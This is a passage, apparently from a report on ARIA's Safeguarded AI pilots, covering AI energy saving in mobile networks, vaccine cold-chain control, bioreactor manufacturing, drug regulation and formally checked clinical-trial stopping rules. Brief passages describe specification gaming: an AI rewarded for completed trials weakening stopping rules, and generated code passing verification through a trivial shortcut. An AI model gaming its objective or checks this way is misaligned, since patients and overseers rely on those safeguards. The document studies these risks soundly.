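|---|---|---|
| MTN and ZTE, Cape Town | 13.5% per site | 2.8% from standard energy-saving features |
| Turkcell, 104 sites in Istanbul | 10% | Sites already using suppliers' energy-saving features |
| Vodafone UK and Ericsson, test sites | Up to 33% | No separate figure for existing features |
| Vodafone UK and Ericsson, 5G deep sleep | Up to 70% | Low-traffic hours only |
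| Net AI | Typically 10–35%, up to 60% at some antennas | No baseline given |

Energy savings from AI should be judged against what the equipment already saves without it. In Cape Town, AI added about 11 percentage points to the savings from the equipment's existing features, and the Istanbul trial found a similar gain. GSMA reports savings of 5–15% from live deployments of several kinds of AI, including some that manage data-centre cooling. An operator that already uses ordinary sleep features should probably expect AI to save about 10%, and treat a figure such as 70% as the best result under favourable conditions.

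The EU's Smart Networks and Services programme has funded larger collaborations. In a software emulation of cells and users, BeGREEN cut energy use by up to 40% with no loss of service quality. ORIGAMI, a project on 6G networks, reports a 30% power saving in radio units, which are only part of a base station. These results are not directly comparable with each other or with the company trials.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the EU's account of ORIGAMI's first 18 months, also mentions 99.999% reliability. This measures how often computers finish processing on time, not how often customers have a signal. With one deadline every millisecond, the computers could still miss one every 100 seconds, although a network can often resend the affected data. The project filed several patents, so its partners will keep some of the commercial benefit of the public money.

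A fair figure would also subtract the electricity the AI uses. Sthankiya and colleagues found that researchers often leave this out, and that the published studies do not allow a meaningful comparison. A forecaster like Net AI's, which covers thousands of antennas with one model, probably uses little electricity. If 2,000 cells each save 220 watts, they save 440 kilowatts in total, enough to run hundreds of ordinary servers.

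### What Net AI delivered

Net AI used ARIA's money to build synthetic network data and realistic test environments, where operators can try energy-saving decisions before applying them to live networks. This fits what ARIA wanted from a pilot. It could also help others, because operators treat data on their power use as commercially sensitive, so outside researchers struggle to get it. But rivals may not benefit, since ARIA's teams own much of what they build.

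Net AI does not appear to have published any safety results from the project, such as a specification, a proof, or a count of how often its software would leave a cell switched off when people needed it. Its public figures are about energy. ARIA let the existing pilots finish but cancelled the second phase, which was the obvious source of money for a trial with an operator.

The company also has other public support through ORIGAMI, which lists it as a partner alongside Telefónica and NEC. The partnership could give it access to equipment and operating data that a small company lacks. It would need such data to show that its synthetic networks behave like real ones, which the German train project could not show for its simulated railway. An operator could start cheaply by running the controller in the background for a few months, without letting it switch anything, and counting the sleep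 orders that would have left customers without service.

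## Supply chains: getting medicines made and delivered

A mobile operator owns its network and can record every command its software sends, but a medicine usually passes through several companies between the factory and the patient, each of which keeps its own records. SAILS, ARIA's pilot on pharmaceutical supply chains, spent 2025 studying whether AI could safely make decisions in such a system.

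HASH, the start-up that leads the project, makes software that combines a company's data and simulates its decisions. According to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025), its partners at the University of Oxford include Dave Parker, one of the creators of PRISM, and Adrián Puerto Aubel, who specialises in modelling business processes.

The team held over 100 interviews with more than 80 supply-chain professionals at over 40 companies. ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, HASH's public report on the work, also describes a library of supply-chain processes. The team turned these into mathematical models with researchers at Oxford and elsewhere. Because companies guard their records, the team generated synthetic data to test its ideas.

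Some medicines tolerate supply errors much better than others. Paracetamol keeps for a long time and survives a warm warehouse. Insulin and vaccines come from living cells, usually need refrigeration and expire sooner. Some newer treatments are made from the patient's own cells, so manufacturers cannot keep spare stock. A company often cannot send one country's stock to another, even when the product is chemically identical, because the approvals, labels and packaging differ.

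### What planners do with AI

Some of the companies wanted a supply chain that would detect and respond to disruptions with little human help. Others used AI mainly to write up meetings. Large companies were not consistently ahead of small ones, and few companies, large or small, had a staged plan for adopting AI.

Most of the people HASH spoke to wanted to approve or change an AI's decisions before they took effect, but existing tools rarely allowed this. If a tool gave no reasons for its advice, staff often repeated the analysis by hand, even when the tool was seldom wrong, so using it added to their work.

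Planners also overrode their software because they knew things it didn't account for. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) gives examples from the first 35 or so interviews. One planner said "this market always overforecasts that particular product". Another said the planning system had the wrong times for switching a production line from one product to the next.

HASH argues that mathematical guarantees would help with this lack of trust. They might help only partly, because a planner who has proof that moving a shipment breaks no safety rule will still want to know why moving it is a good idea. HASH also hopes to sell software to these companies, so it has a financial interest in finding that they need it.

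### Six possible uses

HASH proposed six uses for AI with safety guarantees. Each has several safety requirements, and the table gives one example for each.

| Use | What the AI would recommend | Example of a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive temperature management | Rerouting, pausing or replacing a shipment at risk | Never deliver a batch that still needs a quality assessment |
| "Golden batch" manufacturing | Settings for moving a recipe from the laboratory to a factory | Stay within the equipment's limits for heat, pressure and stirring speed |
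| Supplier management | Auditing a supplier or moving orders elsewhere | Do not interrupt critical supplies while a new supplier gets ready |
| Production planning | Realistic production rates and transport times | Do not improve one product's output by harming a more important one |
| Long-range capacity planning | Sites to build, expand or close over 5–10 years | Avoid a serious shortage of a critical medicine |
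| Disruption response | Speeding up, moving or making stock during a shortage | Do not harm one region or group of patients disproportionately |

The manufacturing limits are the easiest to turn into a specification because they are numbers that an instrument can measure. "Disproportionate" harm needs a definition, and doctors, companies and patients might not agree on one. Capacity planning depends on demand ten years ahead, and HASH accepts that an AI could give only probabilities under stated assumptions.

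### A vaccine shipment that is getting too warm

Many vaccines must stay between 2°C and 8°C. Companies pack temperature sensors with them, but often learn of a problem only after it has happened. After a reading outside the range, called an excursion, companies assess whether the product is still usable, and they sometimes throw away undamaged medicine.

HASH's proposed system would combine live temperature and location readings with weather forecasts, customs status, past journey times and test results for the packaging. It would predict whether a shipment was likely to leave its temperature range, then choose whether to let the journey continue, put the box in cold storage, change the route or send replacement stock.

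Suppose a box of vaccine is at 5°C, has run out of coolant, and is warming by 0.3°C an hour. It will reach 8°C in 10 hours. The hospital is seven hours away, but one journey in 20 on this route takes more than 10 hours. Stopping at a nearby cold store would reduce the chance of the vaccine getting too warm from 5% to 0.1%, but would delay delivery by a day. The cold store is clearly the better choice if the hospital has enough vaccine for three days, but a doctor might well prefer the 5% risk if the hospital will run out tonight.

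The proposed specification has four rules:

- Never recommend an action that increases the risk of an excursion.
- Never allow delivery of a product that has failed or needs an assessment after an excursion.
- Always detect excursions and respond to them correctly.
- When redirecting products, make sure that overall business and patient needs are met, for example by not taking stock from a higher-priority destination.

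The delivery rule is the easiest to enforce. A small program could block the release of a batch until a qualified person has signed the assessment. The detection rule depends partly on hardware, because software cannot detect a temperature excursion if the sensor is broken or sits in the coolest corner of the box.

The rule about excursion risk can conflict with patients' needs. Continuing to the hospital carries more risk than using the cold store, so a strict controller would have to choose the cold store even if patients would go without vaccine tonight. A better specification would limit both the chance of spoiling the batch and the chance of running out, and refer the case to a person when no action meets both limits.

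In a post for the research lab Ink & Switch, HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, separates what the controller should improve, such as cost and delay, from what it must never do. "Never" here means with a probability below an agreed limit, which would probably be lower for a childhood vaccine than for a painkiller.

HASH models these journeys with Petri nets, diagrams that show how things move between states. Each token represents a batch and sits in a place such as "in the lorry", "in the cold store" or "in quarantine", and events move it between them. In the version HASH uses, each token also carries values, such as the batch's temperature, that change over time and partly at random.

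A computer can search such a diagram for any sequence of events that takes a batch from "too warm" to "delivered" without an assessment. If no such sequence exists, the delivery rule holds in the model in any weather, because the result depends only on which events can follow which. The chance of an excursion is harder to guarantee because it depends on estimates of delays and temperatures.

HASH wants the system to pass critical or very uncertain cases to a person, who could always override it. For the vaccine, a sensible fallback would be to put the box in cold storage and quarantine it until a quality specialist decides what to do. The same fallback would be much worse for a treatment made from a patient's own cells, because nobody could send a replacement and the patient might be too ill to wait.

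HASH cites estimates that Europe loses €4 billion of vaccines a year in refrigerated transport and storage, and that temperature excursions cost the pharmaceutical industry more than $35 billion a year worldwide. It does not estimate how much of these losses its system would prevent.

Part of the saving could come from discarding less medicine that is still usable. Suppose a manufacturer has shown that its vaccine can tolerate a total of 48 hours at room temperature. A single six-hour exposure is harmless, but three 20-hour exposures add up to 60 hours and ruin the batch, even though each is within the limit. A system with the full temperature history could save the first batch and reject the second. It would need very strong evidence that it is accurate, because a spoiled vaccine can look exactly like a good one.

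### Eight handovers

Suppose a vaccine shipment changes hands eight times between the factory and the clinic, and each handover goes right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole journey goes right is 0.99^8, or about 92%, so roughly one shipment in 13 will have at least one error. For 99% of shipments to arrive without an error, each handover would have to go right about 99.87% of the time.

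Real handovers are rarely independent. A lorry that leaves late may miss its flight, and a heatwave can affect every stop on the route. This does not necessarily make error-free journeys rarer. If each handover still goes right 99% of the time overall, at least 92% of journeys must be free of errors, and as many as 99% could be if the errors always happened on the same few journeys.

Dependence between errors does more damage when a shipment can survive one error but not two. If errors are independent, about 0.27% of journeys have two or more. If errors always came in pairs, 4% of journeys would have two, about fifteen times as many, even though each handover would be just as reliable.

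Errors that affect many shipments at once are even worse. If a company sends 1,000 shipments a day and errors are independent, about 77 shipments a day would have at least one error, and the company could keep replacement stock for them. Suppose instead that a faulty software update misdirects every shipment on one day in 100, and nothing goes wrong on the other days. The average falls to 10 affected shipments a day, but the company may have no replacements on the bad day. Using the same AI at every handover could make such failures more likely, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

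A world model therefore has to include causes that affect many shipments at once. Vilkinsons gives the example of a distribution plan that is safe in normal times but fails when a supplier breaks down, a port closes and demand jumps, all at the same time. Company records may contain no example of that combination. A model that treated the three events as independent would greatly underestimate the risk in a pandemic.

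### The rules that nobody wrote down

The most consistent barrier HASH met was getting usable data. Data from large companies often lack the decisions that determine how the system works, and even complete data would leave out many of the rules that experts follow. In an interview, ARIA's *HASH* (2026), Vilkinsons said that a process that looks like 10 steps may really have 50 steps and 20 branches, with several procedures for escalating problems. People also used words such as "model" and "specification" differently, and sometimes took a while to notice.

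Pickering, who led HASH's supply-chain research and had worked in planning at AstraZeneca, found that companies track stock levels and customer service closely but rarely record how they made a decision or which options they considered. When something goes wrong, they can't see the reasoning that led to it.

Errors in a world model are a serious problem for any proof based on it. Suppose the planners at a medicine distributor know that one cold store has nobody to unload lorries on Sundays, but the company's database lists it as open every day, and so does the world model. An AI could then prove that sending a warm shipment of vaccine there on a Sunday is safe, when in fact the vaccine would spoil because nobody was there to unload it.

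The AI may also be more likely than a person to make this mistake, because a controller that searches for the best option in the model will tend to pick options that the model overrates. If the store is the nearest one, for example, it will look like the best option every Sunday.

The planners never send anything to the store on a Sunday, so the records contain no Sunday failures, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error. Careful drivers' records don't show the danger of fog for the same reason. Unlike the clinic with its battery, the distributor first has to find out that there is something to measure.

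HASH addresses this by spending a lot of time with the experts. It has worked on a tool that records why a planner rejected a recommendation, and each override could then be used to correct the model. It would also help to show planners the AI's proposed actions and ask what would go wrong, because the person who knows about the locked yard might never think to mention it in an interview but would spot the mistake immediately.

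Synthetic data cannot replace this work. If HASH's simulator leaves out Sunday closing, the data it generates will leave it out too, and tests on that data won't show whether the AI can handle it. HASH says customers' real data are still necessary to check that a product meets their needs.

The need for local knowledge also limits how much other companies can gain from the public money. They can reuse HASH's general models of shipping and production, and anyone can read its findings. But each company would have to pay to find the local problems, like the locked yard, in its own supply chain.

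### Six steps to automation

HASH does not expect companies to begin with an AI that acts alone. ARIA's report on the project sets out six steps:

1. Combine data from different systems and use the same names for the same things.
2. Write down how people make decisions and what a good result looks like.
3. Introduce simple monitoring tools that help staff notice problems sooner.
4. Add predictions of what might go wrong.
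5. Let the AI recommend actions, simulate the consequences and have people approve or reject them.
6. Automate suitable decisions, with a tested specification, a world model that experts have checked, and a way for people to intervene.

A company can extend the system gradually, from minor decisions to important ones or from one product to many. This is sensible because the early steps are useful in themselves and produce the information the later ones need. But a company could stop at the third or fourth step with a better dashboard and no safety guarantee. That might be a good purchase for the company, but it would not help ARIA find out whether guarantees make AI more valuable.

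HASH also met practical obstacles. Suppliers may refuse to share data, security reviews are slow, and some companies are too busy replacing their main business software to try anything else. To make a pilot easier to accept, HASH offers partners its platform for free and favours uses that need little new equipment.

It planned to run pilots with multinational companies in 2026. In June its chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, said pilots were under way, and Vilkinsons hoped to work with companies in medicine, chemicals, defence and food over the following year. HASH has also built its open-source Petri net software, Petrinaut, into its platform.

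By late 2026 neither ARIA nor HASH appeared to have published results from a pilot, such as the number of excursions prevented or unsafe recommendations blocked. The project has produced a good account of the problem and some tools for tackling it, but no public evidence yet that a guarantee works in a real supply chain.

### Medicines grown in living cells

Another ARIA pilot deals with an earlier stage, the manufacture of biological medicines. Mirco Giacobbe and Leonardo Stella of the University of Birmingham are working with AstraZeneca in Cambridge. According to a job advert on Jobijoba, the project aims to develop mathematical models and algorithms to analyse these manufacturing processes, with an emphasis on formal safety specifications.

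Factories make many of these medicines in bioreactors, tanks in which living cells produce the drug. The cells need the right temperature, acidity, food and oxygen, and they change those conditions as they grow. Suppose a model uses a doubling time of 24 hours, but the cells really double every 22. After five days there will be 37% more cells than predicted, and they may use up the oxygen. If the controller measures the cells every day and corrects its forecast, the error before each correction is only about 6.5%. A guarantee would therefore have to cover the measurements as well as the model of cell growth.

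According to ARIA, Giacobbe also leads a project called "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic" in the theory part of the programme. The clinic's battery had a supermartingale certificate for a simpler requirement. Temporal logic can express requirements about the order of events, such as "whenever oxygen falls below its target, it recovers before the next feed". Such requirements suit a bioreactor, where a brief dip in oxygen may be harmless but a long one can ruin the batch.

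The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists the project as active from January 2025 to the end of November 2027, nearly three years and much longer than ARIA originally planned for a pilot. The university does not explain the difference, and the partners do not appear to have published a specification or a certificate for a real manufacturing process. AstraZeneca could supply what a university lacks, including production records and people who know how a batch fails, but it has strong commercial reasons to keep this information secret.

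### What manufacturing rules require of AI

Medicine makers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules for ensuring the quality of their products. The rules require them to validate each process, which means showing that it reliably produces medicine of the required quality. They apply whether or not a company uses AI. In *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter considers the existing American and European rules flexible enough to accommodate AI.

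The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already enforced this. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Purolea Cosmetics Lab used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate quality checks. *What You're Not Told by AI* (Hubmayr) quotes the manufacturer's explanation for not validating its process: "The AI never told us it was required." The FDA still held the company responsible.

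The EU is preparing specific rules, called Annex 22, for AI in medicines manufacturing. European regulators published a draft in July 2025 with PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. The draft covers critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. For these, it would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Models that keep learning "should not be used", nor should large language models or other generative AI. Companies could use generative AI for less critical work if qualified staff made sure its output was suitable.

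Validation depends on the system staying close enough to the version the company tested. A model that keeps learning after testing may behave differently. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, adds that an outside supplier can change a language model without the factory noticing, and that the factory cannot show its test questions were absent from the model's training data.

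He also points out that factories already rely on people, who vary widely, and manage this through training, monitoring and personal responsibility. He would test a particular person using a particular version of an AI for a particular task. This is a reasonable way to judge an AI assistant, but a factory would still need some protection against shared errors, because every copy of a model can make the same mistake on the same day, while people tend to make different ones.

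The draft also says that a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Suppose human inspectors miss 1% of cracked vials. To show that it misses fewer, a model would have to catch 300 cracked vials in a row, as with the German trains' obstacles. The draft requires enough test data for each relevant subgroup, so five types of crack could require 1,500 cracked vials. The factory would also have to know its inspectors' miss rate, and according to Drapeau most organisations have never measured theirs.

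Other provisions cover problems that HASH and the train makers faced. Under the draft, companies should keep test data away from the people who develop the model, check that the model relies on relevant features, and consider having it return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. The draft advises against generated test data unless the company can fully justify it, so HASH's synthetic records would be weak evidence for a critical use in a factory.

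A company may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to monitor that person's performance, which can be hard. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a tool that graded the seriousness of problems at several factories. Because it had learned from a site that made sterile products, it looked for words such as "sterile". At a packaging site it graded every problem as low or medium, although some deserved a high rating. Reviewers approved each result because it looked plausible, and the company noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of results.

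The ban on learning and generative models may not remain in the final text. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and GMP Publishing reports that many respondents wanted rules based on risk and intended use instead of a ban on particular technologies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop in summer 2026 on how to accommodate such models. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the agency's questions to experts, including how reliably safeguards can catch invented data and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and human oversight.

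Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026. EMA's inspectors aimed to give the European Commission a final text by the end of the year, according to *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026). EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date. The annex will also matter in Britain, because factories that export medicines to the EU have to meet EU manufacturing standards.

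The draft covers manufacturing, so it would apply more clearly to golden batches and bioreactors than to vaccine transport, which has separate distribution rules. A gatekeeper might fit the draft better than a chatbot, because the factory would run only the finished controller, which could be fixed and predictable. But the draft relies on test data and does not mention mathematical proof, so a manufacturer with a valid certificate would probably still have to do all the testing.

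## Medical research: designing clinical trials

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to show in clinical trials that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. ARIA named these trials as a possible use for its gatekeeper, and one of its nine pilots looked at how AI could help to design them. Trial design seems to meet ARIA's test that the science must be known in principle. Although researchers do not yet know what the drug will do, they can describe the trial itself precisely, including who may join, when doctors examine participants and which results would end it early.

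### The Lindus Health and Oxford project

Lindus Health, which runs trials for drug developers, has partnered with Nobuko Yoshida's research group at the University of Oxford. In its announcement of the project, Lindus Health (2025) described an AI system that would recommend good practice to trial designers and back its advice with mathematical proofs of safety. The company expected trials to be quicker to set up, cost less and contain fewer errors.

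Lindus had already built a model that predicts which trials will end early, according to Clinical Insider's *Lindus receives UK funding for safe AI trial design optimization project* (2025). Such predictions help a company plan, but preventing early endings would be a poor goal for an AI that designs trials. Some trials end early because the drug is hurting people, so an AI rewarded only for completed trials could learn to weaken the rules for stopping a trial.

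Yoshida works on proofs that programs exchange messages correctly, for example that none of them waits forever for a reply. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (Junge, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote, extends such proofs to systems that involve chance. The paper's software translates a description of the messages into PRISM, which calculates a minimum probability that the system never gets stuck. A trial has a similar structure, since a laboratory may have to return a blood test result before a nurse can give the next dose. The method is therefore a plausible fit for trials, but the partners have not publicly explained how their system works.

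By early December 2026 they did not appear to have published any results from the project either, such as a specification, a set of test problems or a comparison with human-written protocols. Lindus has raised more than $80 million from investors and charges a fixed price per study, so it keeps the savings when a trial takes less time to prepare. It therefore had a commercial reason to build a tool that speeds up trial design even without public money.

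### What a formal check could find

A trial's protocol states the trial's purpose and how everyone involved must conduct it. An AI could suggest changes to almost any part of the protocol.

| Part of the protocol | What an AI might propose | What a formal check could show |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | Admitting people over 75 | Some patients can satisfy all the rules at once |
| Visits and tests | Fewer hospital visits | Nobody goes too long without a safety test |
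| Treatment | Raising the dose after four weeks | No sequence of steps exceeds the maximum dose |
| Size and analysis | Recruiting fewer people | The trial can probably detect an effect of a stated size |
| Stopping rules | An extra look at the results | The chance of a false positive stays within its limit |
| Medical question | Measuring blood pressure instead of strokes | Nothing about whether the answer will help patients |

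Suppose a diabetes trial admits only people who have taken metformin for at least three months, but excludes anyone who has taken a biguanide in the past 30 days. Metformin belongs to the group of drugs called biguanides, so nobody currently taking it can join. A computer can find this contradiction only if its model of the world includes the fact that metformin is a biguanide.

A trial protocol can break its own limit on the time between safety tests in ways that are hard to spot. Suppose a drug can damage the liver, and the protocol allows no more than 30 days between liver tests. If visits are scheduled every 28 days but each may take place up to three days early or late, a participant who comes early to one visit and late to the next could go 34 days without a test. A formal check would cover every permitted combination of dates.

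These checks depend on someone translating the protocol correctly. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) examines a system in which one AI agent turns published eligibility criteria into a formal specification and another writes a program to meet it. The program can pass verification through a trivial shortcut, even if the two agents did not independently interpret the criteria the same way. If both misread "no heart attack in the past six months" as "no heart attack ever", the proof will be valid but the trial will turn away eligible people.

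Some proposed tools would check safety without proofs. In *ClinicalReTrial* (2026), AI agents delete, modify or add protocol criteria to make a trial more likely to succeed, and a language model with access to drug and disease databases judges whether each change is safe. This model can consider medical questions that a formal checker cannot, but it can also make the same kinds of mistake as the AI that proposed the change.

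A formal check cannot establish that researchers are asking the right medical question. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. A large American trial, CAST, counted deaths instead, and found 63 among 755 patients on two of the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo. If the researchers had measured only irregular heartbeats, their trial could have passed every check in the table and they could have concluded that the drugs worked.

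### Two meanings of safety

A trial can harm its participants through a dangerous dose or a missed blood test. A false conclusion can also harm people who were never in the trial. If a trial makes a useless cancer drug look effective, later patients may take it instead of a better treatment.

The safety of trial participants sometimes conflicts with the safety of later patients. When a drug seems to be saving lives halfway through a trial, continuing means that half of the participants go without it. Stopping helps them if the drug works, but early results are often misleading, and if they are wrong, stopping would harm later patients.

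A sensible protocol has separate rules for stopping a trial because of benefit and because of harm. Stopping for benefit should require very strong evidence, because the trial's conclusion will affect many people. Much weaker evidence can be enough to stop for harm, since doing so does not put a useless drug on the market, though it risks abandoning a good drug after a run of bad luck.

### Five looks at the data

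Suppose a company tests a drug that does nothing. It recruits 1,000 people, gives half of them a placebo, and will report a difference if it is significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in at most 5% of trials.

If 1,000 companies did this and each tested its data once, at the end, about 50 would report a difference that does not exist. The drug would seem to help in half of those trials and to do harm in the other half.

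Now suppose each company also tests its data halfway through and stops if the result is significant. About 50 trials stop early with a false result. Of the 950 that continue, about 33 reach a false result at the end, which brings the total to about 83, or 8%. The final test adds fewer than 50 because it reuses the data from the first half, so a trial that showed little effect halfway through will usually still show little effect at the end. With five equally spaced tests, the false-positive rate is about 14%.

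To bring the chance of a false positive back to 5%, the company has to demand stronger evidence each time it looks at the trial data. Statisticians published two standard ways of doing this in the 1970s. The Pocock rule uses the same stricter threshold every time, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule starts with an extremely strict threshold and relaxes it at later looks.

| Participants so far | False positives so far if every test uses 5% | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
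|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 400 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 600 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 800 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Both rules keep the chance of a false positive over all five looks at 5%. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial that would need 1,000 people with a single test needs up to about 1,210 under the Pocock rule and up to about 1,030 under O'Brien–Fleming. However, the Pocock rule makes it easier to stop early when a drug works very well.

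### A specification that a computer can check

Both rules must keep the chance of reporting a difference at any look to at most 5% if the drug has no effect. This requirement is a specification, like the limit on the clinic's battery running out. The world model describes how the results would vary by chance, and a computer can calculate how often they would cross a threshold.

It can also simulate the trial. If it runs 100,000 simulated trials of a useless drug, its estimate of a 5% false-positive rate will usually be within 0.14 percentage points of the truth, which is accurate enough to distinguish 5% from 8% or 14%. But if a rule's true rate is exactly 5%, about half of such simulations will give an estimate slightly above 5%, so they cannot quite prove that the rate does not exceed 5%.

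*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a programming language for stating statistical claims precisely. A researcher enters the design, hypothesis and statistical test, and the software uses the proof assistant Lean to prove the error limit where it can. If the researcher replaces a fixed number of participants with an unspecified stopping rule, the software no longer accepts the original guarantee. It prompts the researcher for the missing justification but does not mark the trial as wrong.

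When researchers plan several looks at the data, the software divides the allowed error between them. Five looks could have 1% each, for a total of at most 5%, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. This argument is easy to check, but dividing the error this way is stricter than necessary. The real false-positive rate would be about 3.3%, so the company would need more participants than under a rule that accounts for the overlap in the data. The proof also assumes that the test at each look has the error rate the researcher entered.

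Manathunga tested the software on 102 published designs for small, early trials that can stop after a first stage. In one, doctors treat nine patients and stop if none respond. Otherwise they treat 15 more, and the drug passes if at least three of the 24 respond. If the true response rate is 5%, the trial stops after nine patients 63% of the time and wrongly passes the drug 9.3% of the time, which is within the design's limit of 10%. If the true rate is 25%, the drug passes 90.3% of the time. Lean proved the error limit for every response rate from zero to 5%, whereas a simulation would have covered only the rates someone chose to try. It also proved the error and power limits of the other 101 designs.

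These proofs are good evidence that formal methods can handle part of trial design, although they came from a different project and the designs are simple. Larger trials are harder to handle this way. Manathunga also encoded part of AstraZeneca's plan for a lung disease trial with about 500 people in each group. The software could prove how the error limits of several tests combine, but the limits of the individual tests had to come from the statistical literature.

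A proof about a stopping rule also assumes that the company follows the rule. An unplanned sixth look at the data after a disappointing result would break the guarantee. This may matter more as trials become faster. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* describes two cancer trials, run by AstraZeneca and Amgen, in which FDA scientists can see results as they emerge. Seeing data more often does no statistical harm if nobody acts on it, but the protocol must specify in advance when a result may change the trial. Another option is a betting test like the one that monitored the clinic's battery, because its limit on false alarms holds no matter how often anyone checks the data.

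### What regulators ask

Drug regulators have mostly approached AI by asking how much a decision depends on it and what happens if it is wrong. The most detailed version of this approach is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance that sets out seven steps for judging whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. It covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including in manufacturing.

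FDA's example is a drug that occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. FDA works through only the first three steps of this example, so the figures and the later steps below are illustrative.

1. Define the question. Which participants are at low enough risk to go home after their dose?
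2. Define the model's role. It will predict the risk from each person's characteristics and laboratory results, and nothing else will influence the decision.
3. Assess the risk. The model's influence is high because it decides alone, and the consequence of an error is high because someone could have the reaction at home. The overall risk is therefore high.
4. Plan the evidence. The company describes the model and its training data, and reserves data from a separate trial for testing. It decides that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people sent home may have the reaction.
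5. Carry out the plan. Of 1,000 people in the test data, the model puts 600 in the low-risk group, and none of them had the reaction.
6. Report the results, including any departures from the plan. If 2% of all participants have the reaction, a useless model would have put about 12 of them in the low-risk group, so this one clearly works. But 600 people without a reaction show only that the rate is below 0.5%, with 95% confidence.
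7. Decide whether the model is good enough. It has not met the limit of 1 in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 low-risk people without a reaction.

The company could then collect more data, change the model or give up the idea. It could also reduce the model's influence, for example by keeping everyone in hospital for the first six hours and requiring a doctor to agree before anyone leaves. FDA would expect the company to test the doctor and the model together, because a doctor who always agrees with the model adds no protection.

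It is less clear how the seven steps apply to an AI that designs trials. They do not cover AI that only makes work more efficient, for example by drafting documents, if it does not affect patient safety or a study's reliability. Software that types up a statistician's stopping rule would probably be exempt, but software that chooses the rule might not be. The FDA encourages companies to ask early, and has two programmes in which they can discuss AI in trial designs.

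A formal check could make such an application easier. FDA treats a model as less influential when there is other evidence, and a stopping rule is easy to check independently. If a statistician can recalculate the 5% limit, it matters much less whether a person or an AI wrote the rule. This does not apply to the choice of a medical question, because nobody can check that choice by calculation.

The FDA guidance was still a draft in mid-October 2026, about 18 months after the comment period closed, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026). Even a final version would only be a recommendation. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer made the pace of its AI policy uncertain, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. The agency has experience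 with AI, having received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

In January 2026 FDA and EMA published ten joint principles for AI throughout a medicine's life. The principles, listed in EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, include a clear context of use, good data records, expertise from several fields and testing in proportion to risk. They are consistent with FDA's seven steps but much more general, so a company could not use them to work out how many patients it needs in a test.

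The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), applies to trials whether or not they use AI. Regulators and drug companies agreed on the current version in January 2025. The guideline's two main aims, protecting participants and producing reliable results, correspond to the two meanings of safety. A protocol must state when the researchers will analyse the data and what would make them stop the trial, and companies must validate their computer systems in proportion to the risk.

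Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared ICH E6(R3) with other rules and standards for AI and computer systems. The researchers, several of whom work for AstraZeneca and the trial company IQVIA, found broad agreement on managing risk, protecting data and controlling changes. They found no minimum requirements for limiting what an AI agent may do alone or for reconstructing how it reached a recommendation. These gaps matter in trial design because an agent can correctly calculate how many participants a trial needs, but from an unrealistic assumption about who will join.

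EU law is unlikely to fill this gap. Most uses of AI in developing medicines fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). Separate rules apply to AI sold as a medical device.

### Do human reviewers already catch these errors?

Every drug trial already goes through several human checks. Statisticians write the analysis plan, an ethics committee reviews the protocol, and a regulator usually has to authorise the trial. Any competent statistician would object to five uncorrected tests at the 5% level. On this view, a proof adds expense to a process that works and cannot catch the errors that matter most, such as measuring heartbeats instead of deaths.

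The objection is convincing for the best-known errors in large trials, but weaker for small inconsistencies in long documents, which experts do miss. When Manathunga recalculated the 102 published designs, four of the probabilities of stopping early printed in the 1989 tables were wrong by more than half a percentage point. In the lung disease trial, neither the protocol nor the analysis plan stated whether a higher score on one symptom scale was better or worse, although the meaning of the test depended on it. The software could not resolve this, but encoding the plan showed that the assumption was missing.

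Both cases show that formal checks can find issues that reviewers missed, but they don't show how often those issues matter. Neither case is evidence that patients were harmed. All 102 designs still met their error limits, and the people running the lung trial may well have known how to read their own scale.

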